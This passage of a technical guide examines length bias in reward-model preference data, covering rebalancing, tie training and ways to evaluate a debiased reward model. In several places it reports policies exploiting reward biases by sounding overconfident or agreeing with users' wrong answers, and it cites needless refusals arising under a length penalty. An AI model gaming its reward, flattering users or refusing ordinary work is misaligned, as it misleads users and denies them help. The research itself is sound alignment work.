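The difficulty comes from insisting on 50%. Much longer explanations may be better most of the time, just as full answers to harmless requests are better than the curt refusals that misled patterning. A more sensible target is the share of pairs in which the longer response is actually better. Suppose people check 200 of these explanation pairs without seeing the labels and find the longer response better in 90%, with a standard error of about two points. The developer can then weight the pairs so that the longer response wins 90% of the time instead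 of 97.4%. Its wins get a weight of 0.92 and its losses 3.85, and the effective sample size is about 1,270. If annotators also make random mistakes, the right target is somewhat closer to 50%, because those mistakes pull the original share that way too.

Balancing each prompt type separately also changes the mix of prompts. In the earlier split of all 10,000 pairs, balancing each type to 50% reduces explanations from half of the dataset to 35%. Multiplying the weights of the remaining explanations by 1.43 and those of the factual questions by 0.77 restores the original mix but slightly reduces the effective sample size.

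### Checking coverage

A coverage check compares the same table for the original and edited data. Each row is a combination of prompt type, size of length gap and winner. The entry is the number of pairs for subsampling or filtering, and the effective sample size within that row for weighting. The rows to look at first are those that shrank by the largest proportion and those with so few pairs that a handful of wrong labels could distort them.

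To find losses in prompt types that nobody has labeled, a developer can cluster the prompts' embeddings and compare each cluster's share of the data before and after rebalancing. If a cluster has lost most of its pairs, the simplest fix is to restore some of them and accept slightly more imbalance in that cluster.

Checking coverage matters even more when a score decides which examples to keep. *Data-DPO* (2026) selects a tenth of a dataset of images and text for training a vision-language model. Choosing examples only by how much the target model seemed to prefer them led to a benchmark score of 92.3, compared with 95.3 for choosing at random. The paper attributes the lower score to the selected examples being concentrated in a narrow, easy region. Adding a term that rewards examples unlike those already chosen raised the score to 99.3. The examples are not preference pairs, but a filter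 that ranks pairs by a reward model's confidence carries the same risk.

### Why a 50/50 dataset can still be biased

Even when coverage is good, an even split doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model. A spurious feature can still affect the scores if it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if it correlates with quality. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) works out how much weight the feature gets.

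Suppose a response's score is $w_c$ times its quality plus $w_s$ times its length. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average gaps in quality and length, and $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ the averages of the squared gaps. Let $\Sigma_{cs}$ be the average product of the two gaps, which is positive if longer responses tend to be better.

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its gaps, with a strength of one minus the label's probability. When the score difference $d$ is small, this strength is about $1/2 - d/4$. Training stops when the pushes cancel on average, which gives two equations:

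$$\Sigma_{cc}w_c + \Sigma_{cs}w_s = 2\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_{cs}w_c + \Sigma_{ss}w_s = 2\mu_s$$

Solving them for the length weight gives

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the average length gap, and the second from the correlation between length and quality. The minus sign is there because quality explains part of the length gap when better responses tend to be longer.

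Two hypothetical sets each contain 1,000 pairs, and the longer response wins 600 pairs in each. In the first set, the longer response is better in 75% of pairs, and annotators choose the better response 70% of the time regardless of length. In the second, the longer response is better in 50% of pairs, and annotators choose the longer response 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. Subsampling drops 200 of the longer response's wins from each set. The quality gap and the length gap in each pair are both coded as +1 or −1.

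| | Ignore length: original | Ignore length: balanced | Favour length: original | Favour length: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen is longer and better | 525 | 350 | 450 | 300 |
| Chosen is longer and worse | 75 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Chosen is shorter and better | 175 | 175 | 350 | 350 |
| Chosen is shorter and worse | 225 | 225 | 50 | 50 |
| Average length gap, $\mu_s$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
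| Length and quality, $\Sigma_{cs}$ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Better response wins when longer | 70% | 61% | 90% | 86% |
| Better response wins when shorter | 70% | 78% | 70% | 78% |
| Length weight, $w_s$ | 0 | −0.34 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Balancing removes the average length gap in both sets, but not the correlation. Where annotators favoured length, the length weight falls from 0.40 to 0.16, so some of the bias remains. Balancing also creates a bias where annotators ignored length, so the model scores the longer of two equally good responses 0.34 points lower. This happens because the win rates after balancing make annotators appear to overlook good responses more often when those responses are long.

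The formula is an approximation that works best for small score differences. An exact logistic regression on the balanced pairs gives length weights of −0.41 and 0.27, so the formula gives the right signs but somewhat underestimates the sizes.

Moya and colleagues prove that the length weight is generally non-zero if either the average gap or the correlation is non-zero, and they treat exact cancellation of the two terms as a rare exception. But the terms cancel in the first set's original data because the annotators are equally accurate whether the better response is longer or shorter. A correlation between length and quality therefore does not by itself prove that the original data needs fixing, although the cancellation is especially clean here because the gaps take only two values.

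In practice, a reward model also has to recognise quality from the text, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it identifies the better response only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. In the first set, the length weight on the original data is then 0.28 instead of zero, even though the annotators ignored length, because length is a useful clue for a model that can't judge the content reliably. After balancing, the weight is −0.11. Balancing therefore overcorrects more when the model is good at recognising quality, which may partly explain why some newer reward models penalise length.

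If longer responses are better on average, a reward model that judges only quality, with a length weight of zero, will still score them higher. This may explain some of the correlation between length and score that remained after balancing on RLCD.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, reports that more data of the same kind did not help a small neural network. When the spurious correlation was reversed, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The bias does little harm while new responses resemble the training data, but during policy training they stop resembling it.

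### Biases that persist in current reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, which give an idea of what bias remains after developers have curated their data. The oldest is a small DeBERTa model from 2023. The other four, three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers padded correct answer to wrong one | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure |
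|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9 points |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 31 points |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23 points |
| Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 23 points |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27 points |

The first two columns are for grade-school maths problems. DeBERTa can't distinguish a concise correct answer from a wrong one, but it picks the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer is padded. All four newer models are less accurate when the correct answer is padded. The Ai2 model's accuracy drops 25 points, to slightly above chance. A language model wrote the padded versions, and some may be worse explanations, but that hardly justifies ranking them below a wrong answer.

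Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by taking only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own and adding a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The best model preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and the Ai2 model 58% of the time. When the user suggested the right answer instead, the Ai2 model preferred it 99.6% of the time. Much of its apparent knowledge in such conversations may therefore be agreement with the user.

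The last column shows the effect of beginning an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Every model scored correct answers lower with this opening, and most scored wrong answers lower too. On multiple-choice maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored the hesitant version of a wrong answer above the confident version less than 1% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

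All five reward models showed two less familiar biases. The first is a preference for answer options in certain positions. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, the Skywork Llama model was 24 points more accurate on maths questions with the correct answer at one end of the list than at the other. The second is sensitivity to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a response, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

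### Features that nobody balanced

Length balancing can't be expected to remove these other biases, because it adjusts only for length. Some would be easy to include in the adjustment. For example, a script can search for hedging phrases, and the audit can then show whether responses that contain them lose more often than they should.

Sycophancy is harder to remove, partly because users are often right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from the finished reward models by deleting the direction in the models' activations that best separated agreement from disagreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The same method worked much better for length, hedging and, in several models, position. Balancing the data so that agreeing responses win half the time would have the same problem as the first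 set of 1,000 pairs. Because agreement and correctness go together, it would teach the model to mark down agreement with users who are right.

### Features that are hard to measure

Balancing corrects only the bias that the measurement detects. Suppose annotators prefer the response with a list in 70% of 1,000 pairs, but a script recognises only 80% of the lists because the rest have no bullets or numbers. Discarding list wins until the 800 detected pairs are balanced leaves 240 wins for each side. The 200 undetected pairs still favour lists by 140 to 60. Lists therefore win 56% of the pairs in the resulting dataset, although the script reports 50%.

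Lamparth and colleagues describe features like length as reflecting several mechanisms at once. An extra hundred words may supply a missing step, add a useful example or repeat a conclusion, and balancing on word count treats all three alike.

Different tests of the same model can show length biases in opposite directions. Across responses in RewardBench 2, the Skywork Llama model's scores had a correlation of +0.27 with length, which looks like a preference for long answers, but on the maths problems the model penalised padding. Both results can be true, since long responses in a varied benchmark may often be better, while padding a maths answer adds words without making it more correct. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might weight the data further against length and increase the penalty on padded maths answers.

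### Tendencies from the pretrained model

A reward model starts from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so some of its preferences may come from that training rather than from the preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading reward models by scoring every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a possible answer to a prompt. Llama-based and Gemma-based models differed consistently in the human values their highest-scoring answers expressed, and the underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same differences. To rule out the preference data as the cause, the study trained its own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of data, and the differences persisted.

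That study is about values, and a preference for bullet points may not be inherited in the same way. But the three Skywork models in the table show that surface biases also vary with the base model. They share a training pipeline, yet padding a correct answer lowers the Qwen3-8B version's score by 14 points and the Llama version's by 7.5. The patterning weights that Wang and colleagues computed on Gemma 2 barely helped a Llama model, which also suggests that surface biases depend on the base model.

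Balanced data can weaken a preference inherited from the base model, because a model that always favours the longer response will be wrong on half of the pairs. But this can happen only during training, which often lasts a single epoch. It therefore makes sense to consider test results when choosing a base model, and not to assume that data weights or filters tuned on one base model will suit another.

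### Adding ties

Tie training is the most promising addition for biases that rebalancing can't reach. It adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features, with the preferred response chosen at random. These ties shrink the model's weight on the features that differ. Adding 800 ties that differ in length to each balanced set in the worked example would move the length weight from −0.34 to −0.15 in the first and from 0.16 to 0.08 in the second, so a developer doesn't need to know whether the model favours length or penalises it. Ties also act on features that nobody has identified, as long as some of the pairs happen to differ in them. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model that chose between invented hotels, where details such as the building's age correlated with quality in training. When they reversed that correlation, ordinary DPO got 64% of choices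 right and tie training 87%, while both scored 92% on data like the training set. In *Selective Tie Learning*, they kept the ties on which an ordinary DPO model's implicit rewards differed most. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. On a task with planted emojis, accuracy was 68.4% and 59.3%. All of these tests used features that the researchers controlled, and nobody has yet shown how to find or make reliable ties at scale in natural preference data.

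## Testing a reward model trained on the altered data

To measure the effect of an edit to the data, a developer can train two reward models from the same base model, one on the original pairs and one on the altered pairs, and compare them. It makes sense to start with the tests that need little compute. The first is accuracy, measured separately on pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. The next is the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt, followed by a benchmark that controls for style. The test that needs the most compute is to optimise a policy against each reward model and compare the two policies' outputs.

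### Accuracy by which response is longer

The first test splits held-out pairs by whether annotators chose the longer or the shorter response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses this test to evaluate FiMi-RM, a method that changes the training loss, not the data. A small network learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone, and the reward model then trains with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and those predictions.

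The test pairs came from rm-static, and annotators had chosen the longer response in 58% of them. The last column below is the plain average of the two groups.

| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.4% |
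| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

On Qwen, FiMi-RM has the lowest overall accuracy of the four models but the highest average across the two groups of pairs. Overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger group, the 58% of pairs where the longer response was chosen. Losing a point on that group lowers overall accuracy by 0.58 points, while gaining a point on the other pairs raises it by only 0.42. A debiased model therefore has to gain 1.38 points on the second group for every point it loses on the first to keep overall accuracy unchanged. On Qwen, FiMi-RM lost 7.1 points and gained 8.8,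 a ratio of 1.24, so overall accuracy fell. On Gemma it lost 11.8 and gained 18.8, a ratio of 1.59, so overall accuracy rose.

Some length bias improves accuracy on this test set. If a model's evidence about content is equally strong whichever response is longer, the most accurate model on these pairs adds ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32 points, to the longer response's score.

Reweighting the test set with the formula for training weights fixes this. Pairs where the longer response won get a weight of 0.5/0.58 = 0.86, and the others get 0.5/0.42 = 1.19. The ordinary Qwen model's reweighted accuracy is 0.5 × 80.7 + 0.5 × 56.9 = 68.8%. FiMi-RM, which trailed by 0.4 points before reweighting, now leads by about 0.9. As in training, it is better to compute the weights separately for each size of length gap.

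(The overall figures in the paper are about half a point lower than a 58/42 average of the two groups would give, for reasons it doesn't explain. The difference is nearly the same for every model, so it hardly affects the comparison.)

### What a balanced test set can hide

Researchers need to report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is better, because the average of the two doesn't show the direction of a bias. A model with accuracies of 80% and 60% has the same average as one with 60% and 80%, although the first favours long responses and the second probably favours short ones.

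Equal figures aren't necessarily a good sign either. In the earlier set of 1,000 pairs, annotators ignored length and chose the better response 70% of the time. The longer response was better in 75% of pairs. One reward model might always prefer the better response. An overcorrected model might do the same, except that it wrongly picks the shorter response in 30% of the pairs where the longer one is better.

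| Reward model | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Original test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only quality | 87.5% | 43.8% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Overcorrected | 61.3% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 60.9% |

The perfect judge looks badly biased, with a 44-point gap, while the overcorrected model looks almost perfectly even. Balancing the test set also roughly halves the apparent loss from overcorrection, from 9.0 points to 4.7.

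FiMi-RM's small gap on Gemma, under three points, could mean that the method removed the bias or that it overcorrected. According to the paper, human preferences may depend partly on length. To tell which happened, a developer has to split the pairs by whether the *better* response is longer, which again requires an independent quality label.

### Correlation within a prompt

The second test is the within-prompt correlation between length and score that Singhal and colleagues measured. Responses are grouped by prompt because policy training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. Correlating all the responses at once would also pick up differences between prompts. Suppose two answers to a short question have 40 and 60 words and score 1.2 and 1.0, while two answers to a request for an explanation have 300 and 400 words and score 3.2 and 3.0. The pooled correlation is +0.95, even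 though the shorter answer to each prompt scores higher.

Lamparth and colleagues applied a correction published by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it, to the five reward models from the previous section. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the result within prompts was different. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate of the corrected model's picks against the uncorrected model's.

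| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Ai2, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

All four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. On grade-school maths problems, the same correction pushed them towards longer answers, and the Ai2 model's picks became 3.6 points less accurate.

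The correlation is still a poor predictor of quality. The smallest Skywork model had the largest reversal, but its picks improved slightly. A different correction, from Fein and colleagues, brought the Ai2 model's correlation almost to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the corrected model's picks won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's.

A single coefficient can also miss a curved relation. FiMi-RM's small network showed that scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases declined. A rise and a fall can partly cancel in the coefficient, so a developer should also plot the average score for each range of lengths.

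### Benchmarks that control style

RM-Bench nearly provides the split that the first test needs, because it varies style separately from correctness. However, it varies only length and Markdown, and its responses are fixed, so a reward model that had stopped favouring length and started favouring a confident tone could still do well on it.

General benchmarks also predict a policy's quality only loosely. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after PPO training. They also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which further training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, yet human raters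 found the resulting policy clearly more useful.

### What an optimised policy does

The policy test that needs the least compute is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the one each reward model scores highest, and compares the selected answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses eight answers per prompt. It also reports a DPO test in which each reward model relabelled 8,000 preference pairs and a policy then trained on the new labels. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the starting model, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

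| Test | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, FiMi-RM | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best of 8 | 68.3% | 72.6% | 148 | 125 |
| Gemma, best of 8 | 62.9% | 66.7% | 179 | 123 |
| Qwen, DPO | 58.6% | 62.2% | 254 | 174 |
| Gemma, DPO | 57.4% | 59.5% | 267 | 189 |

The gains are modest for a benchmark of 805 instructions, but all four comparisons improved, and the DPO policies also improved on two other benchmarks. These results are better evidence than the split accuracies that FiMi-RM removed a harmful shortcut, and they include a gain for the Qwen model whose overall accuracy had fallen. The paper doesn't report whether the answers became more confident, more agreeable or differently formatted, so the policies may have learned to exploit another bias.

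### Bias substitution

When someone reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature, optimisation may then move the policy along another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Surface features are correlated, so changing the reward for one can change the others too. For example, the team examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. Pressure towards short answers could therefore encourage flattery.

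Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from the Skywork V2 Llama model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
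|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence from the starting model, so the penalty caused the changes. They are statistically significant at the stronger setting and at or near the threshold of significance at the weaker one. Both policies would have passed a test that measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy. Sycophancy did not change significantly, despite the link found in the Reddit replies.

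The proposed explanation is that hedging makes answers longer. At the stronger setting, dropping a ten-token hedge saves 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers contained fewer hedges or whether the reward model relied more on confidence at that point.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for only four. The increase may therefore reflect damage from a harsh penalty more than a shift towards sounding sure. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

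Miao and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, provide some related evidence from another feature. They trained policies with the same kind of penalty and found that the remaining problem was needless refusals. They showed this with examples but did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

### Why a fixed test cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

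The proof describes each response by three numbers: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three, and the edit removes length from the sum. The reward model, the edit and the test responses are the same in every case, so the test scores are too. The cases differ only in how length correlates with confidence ($\rho_{LC}$) and with quality ($\rho_{LQ}$) in the policy's responses at the start of training.

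Training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the three features are normally distributed with variance 1, rewarding length also raises average confidence by $\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and average quality by $\rho_{LQ}/\beta$. Removing length from the reward takes those amounts away:

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

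With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but another feature moved |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the paper's examples, $\rho_{LC}$ is positive, so confidence falls. The definition of substitution seems too strict because it counts movement in either direction, so it would also include a policy that became less overconfident with no change in quality.

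The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If the responses do come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, a tester can reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

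A companion theorem shows that it is enough to measure quality and every relevant feature in the outputs of the two optimised policies. This is close to true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, a developer needs a list of features to watch, and the theorem does not cover features outside that list.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling $\beta$, so the policy changes less. A reward model trained on altered data may well give more compressed scores, and its policy could then write shorter answers merely because it changed less during training. Comparing the standard deviation of the two models' scores on the same responses will show whether the scores are compressed.

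### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reports enough to establish that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when the researchers retested the methods. Another 12 report better policies but don't track a stated list of features that the method didn't target. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the optimised policy's confidence, one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect.

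This standard is demanding, and missing it isn't evidence that a method failed. The survey lists the length-balancing experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues among those where quality dropped. It treats these results as consistent with overcorrection, though substitution would also fit. But Singhal and colleagues' balanced policy beat the ordinary one on Stack, so the survey's assessment applies to particular settings and not to balancing in general.

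### What carries over to rebalanced data

The GRPO experiment subtracted a length penalty from a finished reward model's score, so every extra token lowered the reward. A reward model trained on balanced data need not penalize length. If its scores don't depend on length, a policy can't raise its reward by deleting hedges to shorten its answers, which removes this particular cause of overconfidence. But balancing can also cause the reward model to score long answers lower, and then deleting hedges would again raise the reward.

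Adding a penalty leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged, but retraining on altered data can change how much the model relies on every feature. If length stops predicting the label, the model may rely more on lists or a confident tone. Testing the reward model's scores would already reveal this shift.

The impossibility proof covers edits that subtract a feature from a given reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion for methods that change the data and retrain, and argue for it in the case of DPO, but don't prove it. The positive result does apply to these methods, because it only compares the policies before and after the change, regardless of how the change was made.

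The developer applies best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run against both reward models, starting from at least two policies of different families. The developer then compares the outputs on quality, length, formatting, stated confidence and sycophancy. The method used to judge quality should not share the reward model's biases, so questions with checkable answers are useful.

If quality falls, the comparison is worth repeating with a weaker edit. For weighted data, raising every weight to the power 0.5 halves the imbalance in log-odds. For large length gaps, the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 become 0.79 and 1.58, and pairs that prefer the longer response then make up 67% of the total weight instead of 50%. If the weaker edit improves on the original data, the full edit was too strong. If no strength helps, length was probably informative about quality.

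| Reading | Tests on fixed responses | Policy optimised against the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Still biased | Easy accuracy well above Hard; padding raises the score of an equally good answer | Answers grow longer, with little gain in quality at equal length |
| Overcorrected | Hard accuracy above Easy; concise wrong answers beat full correct ones | Answers become too short and quality falls; a weaker edit may do better |
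| Shifted to another feature | Can look the same as a fix | Length is under control, but confidence, formatting or agreement with the user changes, and quality does not improve |
| Fixed, as far as the tests can show | Easy and Hard accuracy close together, with Normal accuracy no lower than before | Quality improves from both starting policies, and no other spurious feature on the list moves |
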